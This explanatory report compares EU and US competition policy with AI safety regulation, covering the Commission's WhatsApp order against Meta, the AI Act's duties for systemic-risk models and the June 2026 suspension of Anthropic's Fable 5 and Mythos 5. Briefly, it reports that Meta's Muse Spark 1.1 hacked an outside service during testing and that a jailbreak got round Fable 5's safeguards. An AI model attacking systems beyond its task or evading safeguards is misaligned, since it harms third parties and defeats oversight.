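# Competition Policy and AI Safety Regulation in Relations Between Europe and the United States

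## What do competition policy and AI safety regulation each try to do?

Competition policy, which Americans call antitrust, uses laws and enforcement to stop firms from colluding, abusing market power or merging in ways that harm competition. AI safety regulation is much newer and requires developers to assess, reduce and report serious risks from their AI models. The two developed separately and different officials apply them, but in AI they apply to the same companies. Frontier developers, the firms that build models at or near the highest current capability, are few and mostly American. Some also own the search engines, operating systems and messaging services through which people reach AI.

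Meta is one of these companies, and it offers its assistant, Meta AI, inside its messaging service WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that barred other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. This left Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. The European Commission, the EU's executive body and main competition enforcer, opened an investigation in December. Meta let rivals back in the following March, for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days and to keep it open until the case ends. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appears to dominate consumer messaging and to have abused that position, and the fee had in practice the same effect as the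 ban. Meta said it would appeal. According to Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it complained that the order lets OpenAI and other giants use for free a product that many European businesses pay for. The Commission also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

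None of this depends on whether Meta AI is dangerous. An official responsible for AI safety would begin by asking whether the model that runs the assistant could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or might act outside its developer's control. Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's recent Muse models, hacked an outside service during testing, according to The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The article mainly blames a testing supplier, which had left evaluation environments online with safeguards disabled. The supplier's failure does not by itself explain why the model attacked a target it could reach, and a safety regulator would want to investigate both problems. Opening WhatsApp to rival assistants would not address either of them.

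### The tools of competition law

The argument for competition policy is that a firm without effective rivals can raise prices, narrow choice or stop innovating, and its customers cannot switch to a good alternative. EU law has three traditional tools against this: a ban on restrictive agreements, a ban on abuse of dominance, and merger control.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits independent firms from coordinating in ways that restrict competition, whether that is the purpose or only the effect. The European Commission describes cartels, in which competitors fix prices or divide up markets, as the most flagrant case. According to LexisNexis' *EU antitrust*, the ban also covers agreements that limit production, technical development or investment. A coordinated slowdown, meaning an agreement between rival developers to delay or limit more capable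 models, therefore raises a question under competition law even if everyone involved is acting for safety reasons. An agreement can be exempt if it meets four conditions.

Article 102 allows a firm to hold a dominant market position but prohibits it from abusing that position. The consolidated treaty text (European Union, 2016) lists unfair prices and "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers" as examples of abuse. In 2026 the Commission adopted new guidelines on abuse that shuts rivals out. *The Commission adopts EU Guidelines on abusive exclusionary conduct by dominant undertakings* (CDE Almería, 2026) gives examples including predatory pricing (selling at a loss to drive others out), margin squeeze (charging competitors so much for something they need that they cannot match the dominant firm's own prices), exclusive agreements and refusals to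 supply. The WhatsApp case is close to a refusal to supply. A dominant firm can defend its conduct by showing that it was objectively necessary, or that it produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm and benefit consumers. A dominant firm that cited safety as its reason for keeping rivals off its platform would need evidence to support such a defence.

Merger control concerns changes in ownership. When the combined turnover of the merging firms passes certain global and European thresholds, they must notify the European Commission, which assesses whether the deal would "significantly impede effective competition". According to the Commission's *Mergers Overview*, harmless deals go through unconditionally, and most problematic ones go through with conditions, such as selling part of the business or licensing technology to a competitor. If the firms offer no adequate remedy, the Commission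 must prohibit the merger. Below the thresholds, national authorities may review a deal under their own rules or ask the Commission to take over the case. Such reviews matter in AI because a promising young developer may have hardly any turnover when a larger firm wants to buy it.

### Rules in advance and cases afterwards

The Commission brings cases under Articles 101 and 102 after the conduct has occurred (*ex post*). Officials have to gather evidence and build a case against a particular firm in a particular market, and the firm has rights of defence at every stage. EU law sets no deadline for finishing, and in a market that changes as fast as AI, rivals may be gone before the decision arrives. The Commission can issue interim measures, as it did against Meta, if it finds an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It rarely uses this power, and the Meta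 order is only the second under the procedural regulation that has governed these cases since 2004, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation of 2022, sets rules that apply in advance, or *ex ante*. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper because many businesses depend on it to reach users. Each designation covers a specific core platform service, such as a search engine, an operating system or a messaging service. The company must then follow a fixed list of requirements and prohibitions. For instance, it may not rank its own products above those of competitors, and it must make certain features work with other firms' software. The Commission does not first have to prove that the company is dominant or that a given practice harmed competition in a given market. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Hausfeld, explains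 that legislators wrote the DMA partly to deal with gatekeepers that are "not necessarily dominant in competition-law terms".

Advance rules save time, but only for the conduct and services they list. The DMA does not list AI as a separate category of service, although the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* confirms that existing duties cover AI that a gatekeeper embeds in a designated service. How much further the DMA reaches is contested. The Commission could arguably have pursued Meta under the DMA, since Meta was already a gatekeeper for WhatsApp, but it chose Article 102. Hausfeld infers that the Commission found the DMA too rigid or too unclear. The inference is plausible but rests on little evidence. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, did call the Article 102 route "much more effective", but she was talking about a parallel case against Google.

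Merger control has features of both approaches. Officials step in before a deal closes, as with an advance rule, but they judge each deal on its own facts.

### What safety regulation adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also works in advance, but for a different purpose. According to *Safer and more transparent AI*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while promoting the uptake of AI. A developer can break it without hurting anyone or having any market power. Skipping a required risk assessment is an infringement, much as a drug company may not sell an untested medicine even if it turns out to be harmless.

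The Act places the strictest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. A model can qualify because of the computing power used to train it. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or ability to use tools can also be decisive. Providers of these models have four main kinds of duty.

The provider must first assess how its model could contribute to large-scale harm and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists such harms as attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, offensive hacking, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and AI that escapes human control. The evidence for the assessment comes from testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately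 try to make the model misbehave. Competition law has nothing comparable, because its officials study what firms do to each other and to customers, and a dangerous capability can go unnoticed in a model that nobody has misused yet.

Incident reporting covers what goes wrong despite testing. The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows providers one way to meet their duties. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the code gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and ten days to report a death to which its model contributed. Security duties protect the model, because a thief who copies its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's safeguards.

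Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta declined but is still bound by the Act. Any provider that does not sign must show compliance in some other way.

### Who enforces what

In the EU, the Commission holds much of the power over large developers but divides it among departments. The Directorate-General for Competition handles Articles 101 and 102 and the larger mergers. It can enter company premises, examine business records, question staff about documents and demand information (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2014). The Commission both investigates and decides cases, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. It also enforces the DMA, through a joint team from its competition and digital departments. National competition authorities also apply Articles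 101 and 102 and exchange confidential case information with the Commission.

The AI Office, part of the Commission's digital department, supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require measures to reduce risk. The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. But the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions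 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The AI Office oversees compliance with the Act's bans on harmful practices and its transparency rules when the same company provides both the assistant and its underlying model. National authorities do so for most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for those that EU institutions use.

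The United Kingdom, no longer in the EU, enforces its own competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pursues cartels and abuse of dominance, and it reviews mergers and can block them. Since January 2025 it has also been able to set conduct requirements in advance for firms it designates as having "strategic market status", which is similar to the EU's gatekeeper designation. It can fine companies up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. The UK AI Security Institute, part of a government department, employs technical researchers and tests advanced models, largely with the developers' agreement. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or order it to hold back a model.

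The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) are the main federal enforcers of American antitrust law. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb calls the United States the major exception to the usual practice of giving merger review to a single agency. Both review mergers and bring civil cases, but only the Justice Department can prosecute cartels as crimes. They generally have to persuade a judge to stop a merger, whereas the European Commission can prohibit one itself. Neither agency is an American counterpart of the EU's AI Office.

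### Why European law reaches American companies

The Commission has authority over the European market, and companies that sell there must follow its rules. It has no general authority over how Meta or OpenAI runs its business in California. The WhatsApp case depended on Meta's position in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), regardless of where Meta wrote its policy.

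Each law can apply to foreign companies because of their business or effects in the jurisdiction. EU merger rules apply regardless of where the merging companies are headquartered, because a merger between two foreign firms changes European markets if both do business in them. In its 2017 judgment on the American chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may act on other conduct abroad if an immediate and substantial effect in the EU is foreseeable. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered. British law also applies to foreign firms through their business in the UK.

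The authorities also have practical leverage. They calculate the maximum fine from worldwide turnover, so a company cannot reduce it by keeping its European subsidiary small. A developer can avoid future obligations by leaving the European market, but it then loses its customers there. Because developers often sell the same model everywhere, a European testing requirement can also change the model Americans get.

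The wording of these laws does not distinguish between companies by nationality. The Commission points out that two gatekeepers, Booking.com and ByteDance, are not American. This is slightly overstated, since Booking.com operates from Amsterdam but has a parent company in Connecticut. TACD (2025), the Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups, concedes that most of the companies designated under EU and UK digital laws have their headquarters in the United States and attributes this to their extreme scale. The political dispute with Washington begins with the very unequal burdens that equally worded laws can still produce.

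The table below sets out the main EU instruments side by side.

| | Articles 101 and 102 | Merger control | DMA | AI Act rules for systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent collusion and abuse of market power | Prevent deals that weaken competition | Keep digital markets open and fair | Prevent large-scale harm from models |
| Trigger | A restrictive agreement, or abuse by a dominant firm | A planned merger above turnover thresholds | Designation as a gatekeeper | Offering such a model in the EU |
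| Timing | After the conduct; interim measures in urgent cases | Before the deal closes | Continuous duties, set in advance | Continuous duties, from development onwards |
| Evidence | Inspections, business records, market analysis | Notification by the firms, market analysis | User and turnover figures, compliance reports | Technical documentation, model tests, incident reports |
| Sanction | Orders; fines up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Conditions or prohibition | Fines up to 10%, or 20% for repeated infringements; break-up as a last resort | Fines up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall |

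## Why do European governments want oversight of large US AI developers?

European governments want more say over large American AI developers for four main reasons. They want to protect the public from dangerous models. They worry about relying on suppliers that a foreign government can cut off. They object to a few companies holding so much market power, and they would like European companies to win more of the business. Politicians often use the word "sovereignty" for several of these aims at once, which makes it hard to tell what a given policy is for.

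Each motive, on its own, would lead a government to act differently. A government concerned only with danger would apply the same rules to French and American models, and would sometimes want to take a model off the market. One concerned only with security of supply would want access to continue, and a Canadian supplier might serve it as well as a European one. One concerned only with market power would welcome a small American company taking customers from a large one. Only a government that wanted to promote European firms would have a reason to prefer a European supplier that was no safer or more reliable than its rivals.

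### Danger and market power

The AI Act is the best evidence that the concern about danger is genuine, because its duties for the most capable models make no exception for Mistral, the leading French developer. Britain has no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, in the weeks before its launch, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

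It is less clear how much governments will give up for safety. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that many companies welcomed a delay to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due in August 2026. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, doubts the more serious warnings altogether. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that big technology companies started the talk of catastrophic risk as a strategy to keep the most advanced technology in a few hands, and that scientists are far from agreeing on the danger. For the Council, concern about market power is a reason to distrust safety rules.

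Specific cases also support the concern about market power. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) warns that a few non-EU companies dominate many layers of digital technology and that customers find it hard to leave them, which may reduce competition and slow innovation. In November 2025 the Commission opened three DMA investigations into cloud computing, two of them to decide whether particular providers should be designated as gatekeepers. OpenAI, another large American company, stood to gain from the WhatsApp order along with smaller European firms, which suggests that the Commission did not open Meta's service only to help European companies.

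### The loss of access in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government export-control order barring all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by nationality (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026), it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

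Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and Anthropic had let only selected partners use it. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. The government's stated reason was national security. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details, and that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration Anthropic had seen, the technique found a few minor, known software flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons therefore comes from Anthropic, which was fighting the order.

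In a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed blocked. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

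The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners and called the risk a shared challenge, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She asked for cooperation on powerful models and urged the EU to reduce its dependence quickly, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Both officials objected to Washington treating allies as part of the danger, but neither denied that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model.

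National politicians spoke more about power. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said that Europe could not settle for being an open market dependent on technologies "designed, funded, and controlled elsewhere", according to Rennolds (2026) in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, treated the shutdown as a defence problem because the best models are now used in drones and cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) quotes him in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* as calling the central issue "a question of our AI capability".

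The alarm reached beyond Europe. On his way to the G7 summit in Evian, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney told reporters in Ireland that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) also quotes Zach Meyers, research director at the Brussels think tank CERRE, as saying that Europe, Canada and others could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. He saw general anxiety about relying on other countries, "and a desire to do something about it, whatever that is".

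US government actions had cut off access to American digital services before, but on a smaller scale. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order, according to the French AI and Digital Council. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. In June 2026, however, Washington cut off entire allied countries without warning.

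### What oversight could have changed

European safety law could not have kept the two models running, because the AI Act does not require developers to continue supplying a model. The European Commission acknowledges this gap in the explanatory text of its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), writing that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

The AI Office's enforcement powers did not begin until August. If they had applied in June, the Office could have studied the alleged jailbreak and told European governments whether it was serious. An independent opinion might have helped them argue with Washington, but Britain's experience suggests it would not have been enough. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Fable's safeguards, and Britain still lost access along with everyone else.

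Competition law would not have helped much either. The Commission's order to Meta concerned a company that had chosen to keep rivals out, whereas Anthropic wanted its European customers back. To order Anthropic to resume supply, the Commission would have had to show that Anthropic had abused a dominant position, and Anthropic could have complied only by defying the US government. The Commission itself notes that the DMA contains no measures to promote sovereign cloud services.

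Competition rules can still make a shutdown less disruptive. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers, and a hospital that can switch quickly loses less when its supplier stops service. Switching helps only while good alternatives remain, and if they are all American, a broader order could cut them off at once.

The episode also shows that the safety motive and the supply motive can conflict. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Washington apparently believed, a European safety regulator might have wanted Fable 5 offline too. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Regulators who can act on safety findings will sometimes interrupt supply. European governments could reasonably accept such interruptions from their own regulators and still object to an unexplained foreign order.

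### How far Europe relies on American technology

The most widely used figure for European dependence, about 80 percent, covers digital technology broadly and is not limited to US suppliers. In its June communication on technology sovereignty, the Commission says that the EU relies on non-EU providers for more than 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Funcas says the EU imports 80 percent of its digital technologies from the United States and China.

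European providers' share of the EU cloud computing market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has not recovered. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 70 percent. Meanwhile, the market was growing fast. The share of EU businesses that buy cloud services rose from 18 percent in 2014 to 53 percent in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Most European providers served a single country or region, and many telecoms companies ended up reselling American services. The American firms had started earlier and had large government customers, such as the Central Intelligence Agency, which gave Amazon a $600 million contract in 2013. This history is one reason to think that public purchasing can help an industry grow.

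The Commission says that the EU makes only about 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends too heavily on the United States and East Asia for chips, including those that run AI. Building more data centres in Europe would not end this dependence, because most of them would still need imported processors.

Reliance on American models is harder to measure. The impact assessment cites an earlier EU risk assessment that identified dependence on a few foreign frontier developers as a significant vulnerability, but this is a qualitative judgement. Computing power gives a rough idea of the gap. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, which leaves Europe with limited capacity to train large models or run them independently. Mistral is the EU's most credible competitor,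 but Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, told a German science media service that it had "fallen far behind" over two years.

### The technology sovereignty package

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the shutdown, the Commission had responded to this dependence with a package of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, along with a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy sector. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europe must not rely on outsiders for the technology behind its hospitals, energy grids and secure services.

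The Commission estimates that the package needs about €422 billion over roughly a decade. Chips account for €120 billion and new data centres for about €200 billion, most of it private money. Another €100 billion would pay for cloud and AI projects, including "gigafactories", computing centres that each have the power of at least 75,000 advanced AI processors. Open-source software would get €2 billion. Nolan notes that the Commission has yet to confirm where the money will come from.

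The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It would also set up a joint research programme with member states, which would include frontier AI. Its most disputed part, on government purchasing, would require member states to assess which public services need protection from foreign interference and match each to one of four levels of cloud service. The table combines the Commission's account of who could qualify for each level with its estimate of how much each would be used, both from Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

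| Level | Who could qualify | Estimated share of uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most large US cloud providers, with services they already offer | 70% |
| 2 | Non-European companies that can show no foreign state interferes | 20% |
| 3 | Companies without a parent outside the EU | 9% |
| 4 | European companies only, under the strictest requirements | 1% |

The percentages come from discussions with three public authorities, so they are little more than a first guess. Virkkunen was slightly less categorical about level 3 than the impact assessment. She said American companies would find level 3 very difficult to reach because of the US CLOUD Act, which allows American authorities to demand data that an American provider stores abroad.

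These levels would not have solved the problem of June 2026, because they classify cloud services. A ministry could run its software in a level 4 data centre and still depend on a model whose developer must obey the US government. The French AI and Digital Council similarly thinks that data centres in France may strengthen the country's position in negotiations but would not stop the United States from having an American service switched off.

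The package is also the clearest evidence that the Commission wants to promote European companies. It would favour European firms in the most sensitive public contracts, according to Daily Sabah's *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity* (2026). The Commission also wants European providers to hold 30 percent of the cloud and AI computing market by 2035, about double their present share. Its most optimistic projection is only 17 percent. If that projection leaves out the new measures, as it seems to, the Act would have to produce nearly all of the growth. Security can explain why a government would keep its most sensitive work away from foreign-owned suppliers, but it less easily explains a target for the whole market, most of which has nothing to do with such work.

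The Commission denies seeking isolation or protectionism. That accusation matters mainly in trade talks. Some supporters of European industry think the Commission has done too little. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads the EuroStack Industry Initiative, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington.

### How governments differ

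France comes closest to using sovereignty policy to build its own industry. President Emmanuel Macron has argued for digital sovereignty for years, and his government has begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system. The French AI and Digital Council wants public buyers to prefer European suppliers and France to build frontier models as well as use them. France also has the most to gain commercially, because Mistral is French. After the shutdown, politicians as far apart as former prime minister Édouard Philippe and Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally called for French or European control of AI, and Bardella called for supporting Mistral.

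Germany has also removed Microsoft products from some public-sector infrastructure. Its industry association Bitkom said after the shutdown that Germany and Europe depended on American goodwill for the strongest models, a view held by German business but not necessarily by the government. Germany also has less of a national champion to defend since Cohere, a Canadian developer, bought the German start-up Aleph Alpha in 2026. Cohere presents its work in Canada and Germany as "sovereign AI", which makes sense if the aim is to depend less on the United States but fits less well with rules that exclude companies whose parents are outside the EU. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

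The United Kingdom puts more weight on technical cooperation with American developers and on its alliance with Washington. It belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led group building secure supply chains for chips and advanced manufacturing, and has proposed "AI Growth Zones" to expand British computing capacity. These ties did not exempt Britain in June. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had chosen "to build the brake" by stressing safety over opportunity. Narayan, responding as minister, also focused on capability but did not blame safety policy.

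The Netherlands, a much smaller country, has likewise been moving public bodies away from Microsoft. Other countries also depend on a supplier in the Netherlands. When the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, the tensions that followed disrupted semiconductor supplies. A small state that hosts an important supplier can therefore have some power over larger economies, but it cannot easily control the consequences of using it. The Netherlands has no equivalent of Mistral for AI models. Geert Wilders, leader of the far-right Party for Freedom, called for Dutch models after the shutdown, but he was speaking for his party, not the government.

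### Is oversight worth much without European models?

Sceptics argue that a government with no capable models of its own can achieve little through oversight. A regulator's heaviest sanction is to take a model off the market. If European hospitals, banks and factories rely on the model, the developer knows that the sanction would hurt them too. Geiping expects serious economic damage from any cut-off once companies build their work around strong AI. Oversight also needs people who understand frontier models, and the French AI and Digital Council says that France offers very few jobs in designing or evaluating them. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that when von der Leyen set out a vision of Europe shaping the AI race in September 2026, sceptics in the European Parliament pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

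American developers want European customers, and Europe can set conditions for selling to them. Several leading American developers have signed the AI Act's Code of Practice, although no European government controls any of them. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe should also use this bargaining power to secure access to American models. He does not believe that Europe can develop competitors to Mythos or Fable 5. He wants European governments to obtain access through contracts, link the contracts to investment in data centres, and back them with credible threats in trade policy.

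Market access gives European governments good leverage when a company is the one resisting, but less against the US government. In June Anthropic was willing to sell and the US government stopped it, so European pressure on Anthropic would have been useless. The US government lifted the controls after talks with Anthropic about safeguards, and European threats had no reported role in the settlement. Röttger's trade measures would at least put pressure on the US government, but they could also invite retaliation.

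Building European models would take much longer and could not bring full independence. *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, from ICLE, a US-based law and economics centre, argues that Europe cannot realistically insulate itself from foreign chips, frontier models, software and finance. A more modest goal is to keep a usable substitute ready. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says alternatives must exist for cyber defenders and essential services such as finance, transport and energy. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggests smaller and more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points is worth an all-out race.

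She is probably right about much office work, where a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off may be the better choice. The choice is harder in cybersecurity, because a defender who loses access to the best model may face an attacker who still has it, and a small difference in ability could decide who finds a flaw first.

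## What does the EU AI Act require of US developers, and how is it enforced?

The AI Act's rules on models apply to any US developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The developer has some documentation duties for every such model. The duties that affect how it tests, secures and releases its models apply only to models with systemic risk, so it must first determine whether its model is one of them.

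### When the stricter rules apply

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. In the autumn of 2026, this exclusion became the main legal obstacle to the Commission's first attempt to enforce the Act over incidents at frontier developers.

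Critics found the definition vague, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), as a Commission text in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* confirms.

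Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* describes two ways a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category. Benchmarks and other technical methods may show that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Alternatively, the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Because benchmark results can be disputed, *Article 51* also contains a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total, a hundred times the figure used to identify a general-purpose model.

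Engineers usually estimate training compute by multiplying three numbers: six, the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is there because a computer performs about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, the estimate is:

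6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than three and a half times the threshold, which the model would cross after about 4.2 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters were active, training on the same data would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply. Developers also have to count the computation used in later stages, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, which can push a model over the threshold after its main training run.

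Compute is therefore an imperfect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. The Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold using criteria such as its number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria also include the number of business and other users, so a widely used model could qualify without being the most capable. The Commission can also change the threshold, and the Act's explanatory text, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve.

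### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition matters more in practice, because a company chooses a model's size and training data before starting a large training run, and so will often know months before release whether the model will meet the threshold. The Commission likewise expects providers to contact it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

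The developer can contest the presumption in its notification by showing that the model, despite exceeding the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument. A company with an unusual model, such as one that had a great deal of training but has weak general abilities, might succeed. A frontier developer that advertises its model as the most capable in the world would find it awkward to argue that the model's capabilities are unremarkable. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons.

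### What the developer then has to do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training data. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, according to The Next Web. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

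Article 55 places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, so they cannot keep using an old test that every new model passes. They must also assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Their cybersecurity must protect both the model and the buildings and computers that hold it.

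Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much, or how many days "undue delay" allows. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of these details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that follows the safety chapter writes a framework stating in advance what level of each risk it will accept. It tests the model against those levels, usually with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and reports the results to the AI Office. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two to fifteen days depending on the type of incident.

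Each developer sets its own acceptable levels of risk, so two companies can both follow the Code and reach different decisions about similar models. The AI Office can question a company's choice, but it has no numerical limit to enforce.

### Who signed the Code, and why it matters

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act until the EU adopts formal technical standards. The AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Commission has to take their commitments under it into account when setting a fine. Signatories can still be investigated. The Commission has warned companies that have not signed to expect more requests for information.

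Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed none, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), which refers to xAI as X. In 2025 xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions went too far. According to CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect*, Meta argued that the rules stifle innovation. Meta also complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

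Some companies that signed had similar complaints. Google warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets. Its signature suggests that it considered a known procedure less risky than trying to persuade the AI Office that another was good enough. xAI, also a critic of the Code, signed only part of it, which suggests that it objected less to the safety duties than to the copyright rules.

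### What the 2026 simplification law changed

The EU amended the Act before much of it had taken effect. The Council, which represents member state governments, approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 29 June 2026. The law entered into force on 27 July.

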